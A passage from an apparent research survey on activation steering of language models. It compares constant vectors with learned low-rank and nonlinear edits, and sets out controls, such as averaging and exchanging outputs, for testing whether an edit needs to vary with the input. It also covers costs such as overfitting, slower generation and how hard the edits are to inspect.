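| Gemma 3 1B | −4.7 | −1.5 | −0.7 | −10.9 |
| Qwen 3 4B | −3.4 | −2.4 | −0.9 | −4.7 |

The rank-8 edit beat the constant by 2.4 to 4.0 points. This is better evidence for input dependence than the IDEEA or Curveball results, because both edits came from the same training procedure. The result also differs from Gröger and colleagues' finding that constants and LoRAs do equally well on tasks. The kind of task may explain some of the difference. On Qwen, most of the gap came from nested list operations, where the rank-8 edit scored 74.0 and the constant 65.3. Evaluating a nested list may require computation that a constant can't get the model to do.

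ReFT, the family that includes LoReFT, did worse than one vector per layer on all three models, and also on Llama 3.1 8B (−2.8 against −1.7), despite having more than ten times as many parameters. Its constraints, or the tokens it edits, may have made it harder to train.

Nonlinear edits did little better than linear ones. After instruction tuning on Llama 3.1 8B, the linear version won 11.0% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo and the nonlinear version won 11.3%, with standard errors of about 0.5 points. After reinforcement learning on math problems, a smaller model scored 84.3% with the linear edit and 84.7% with the nonlinear one. These experiments measured task performance and didn't test refusal or persona edits, but they suggest trying a linear low-rank edit before a neural network.

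### Controls that isolate input dependence

A learned map can perform better because of its training, the number of layers it is applied at, the amount of data it gets or its steering strength. Five controls help separate these explanations from a need to steer different inputs differently.

| Control | Question it answers | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained constant at the same layers, on the same data | Would any trained edit have won? | Adila and colleagues for low-rank edits; Gröger and colleagues for LoRA |
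| Map's output replaced by its average | Does the variation matter? | Gröger and colleagues for LoRA; *Noise Out, Bias In* for steering strength |
| Outputs exchanged between inputs | Does each input need its own change? | None of the learned-map papers above |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Has the map learned a general rule? | Wang, Li and colleagues for toxicity; Jin and colleagues for new concepts |
| Equal damage to fluency | Is one edit merely stronger? | Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues for gates |

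The second control replaces the map's output f(h) with its average over many prompts, computed separately for each layer and added to every input. If the behavior persists, the edit did not need to vary with the input.

If the behavior disappears with the average vector, that vector may be too weak. Suppose the map adds (3, 4) to one input and (3, −4) to another. Both vectors have length 5, but their average, (3, 0), has length 3. Rescaling the average to length 5 and retesting it removes this difference.

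Exchanging the map's outputs between inputs avoids the problem because it keeps every vector's length. Each input receives the change computed for another input, with the same donor prompt used at every layer and a similar token position. If the exchanged changes work as well as the original ones, the map doesn't need to match changes to inputs. For a conditional edit, it helps to exchange changes first within the harmful and harmless groups, then between them. If only the second exchange causes errors, the edit needs a gate but not a new direction for every prompt.

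Steering methods can be tested on unfamiliar concepts or on unfamiliar prompts. Jin and colleagues showed that FLAS works with concept descriptions it hasn't seen, but their prompts were still ordinary instructions. Wang, Li and colleagues fitted a toxicity edit on one collection of conversations and tested it on hostile prompts from another. The nearest-cluster version raised the share of safe replies from 74% to 85%, compared with 79% for ITI. A single fixed feature vector from a sparse autoencoder reached 92%, so the shift to new prompts didn't by itself favor the more flexible edit.

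The last control is to adjust all the edits until they do the same amount of damage, then compare their effects on behavior. A combined score such as AxBench's can't replace this control, because it can be the same for edits that do different amounts of damage. For example, concept, instruction and fluency scores of 2, 1 and 1 have the same harmonic mean, 1.2, as scores of 1, 1 and 2, although the second set of replies is much more fluent.

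When differences are small, training should also be repeated with different random seeds. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), which studies trained vectors, reports the standard deviation across seeds for the overall score and each of its three parts, so readers can see whether a gain is larger than the variation between runs.

### Costs of the extra capacity

A more flexible edit can fit chance patterns in a small training set. The effect was mild in IDEEA. When Wang, Li and colleagues dropped the fixed pairing and let each activation choose any pair of clusters, the TruthfulQA score fell by 0.033 on average. Letting the number of clusters differ as well lowered it by another 0.041. FLAS needs far more data, and when it was trained on only nine concepts, most of its scores on new concepts fell to near zero. Raval and colleagues generated 8,000 to 10,000 conversations per dataset,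 far more than a trained offset usually needs.

Edits also differ in when they slow the model. A fixed vector adds almost no time, and LoReFT works only while the model reads the prompt. FLAS runs its network several times for every new token, which made generation 52% slower on Gemma 2 2B and 39% slower on the 9B model in Jin and colleagues' measurements, though they expect optimization to lower these figures. HyperSteer generates one vector and adds it throughout the reply. It took more than three times as long as the unedited model to process the prompt but added almost no time per token. Curveball converts each token's hidden state to the new coordinates and back.

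Maps with more capacity are also harder to inspect. A constant offset adds the same vector to every input, so examining it once shows exactly what it will add. A low-rank edit reads and writes only a few directions, which can still be listed. Jin and colleagues had to sample FLAS's paths over many concepts and prompts, which reveals the usual pattern but can miss a harmful change on an unusual prompt. Limiting the length of the added vector would limit the size of such a change, but not its direction.
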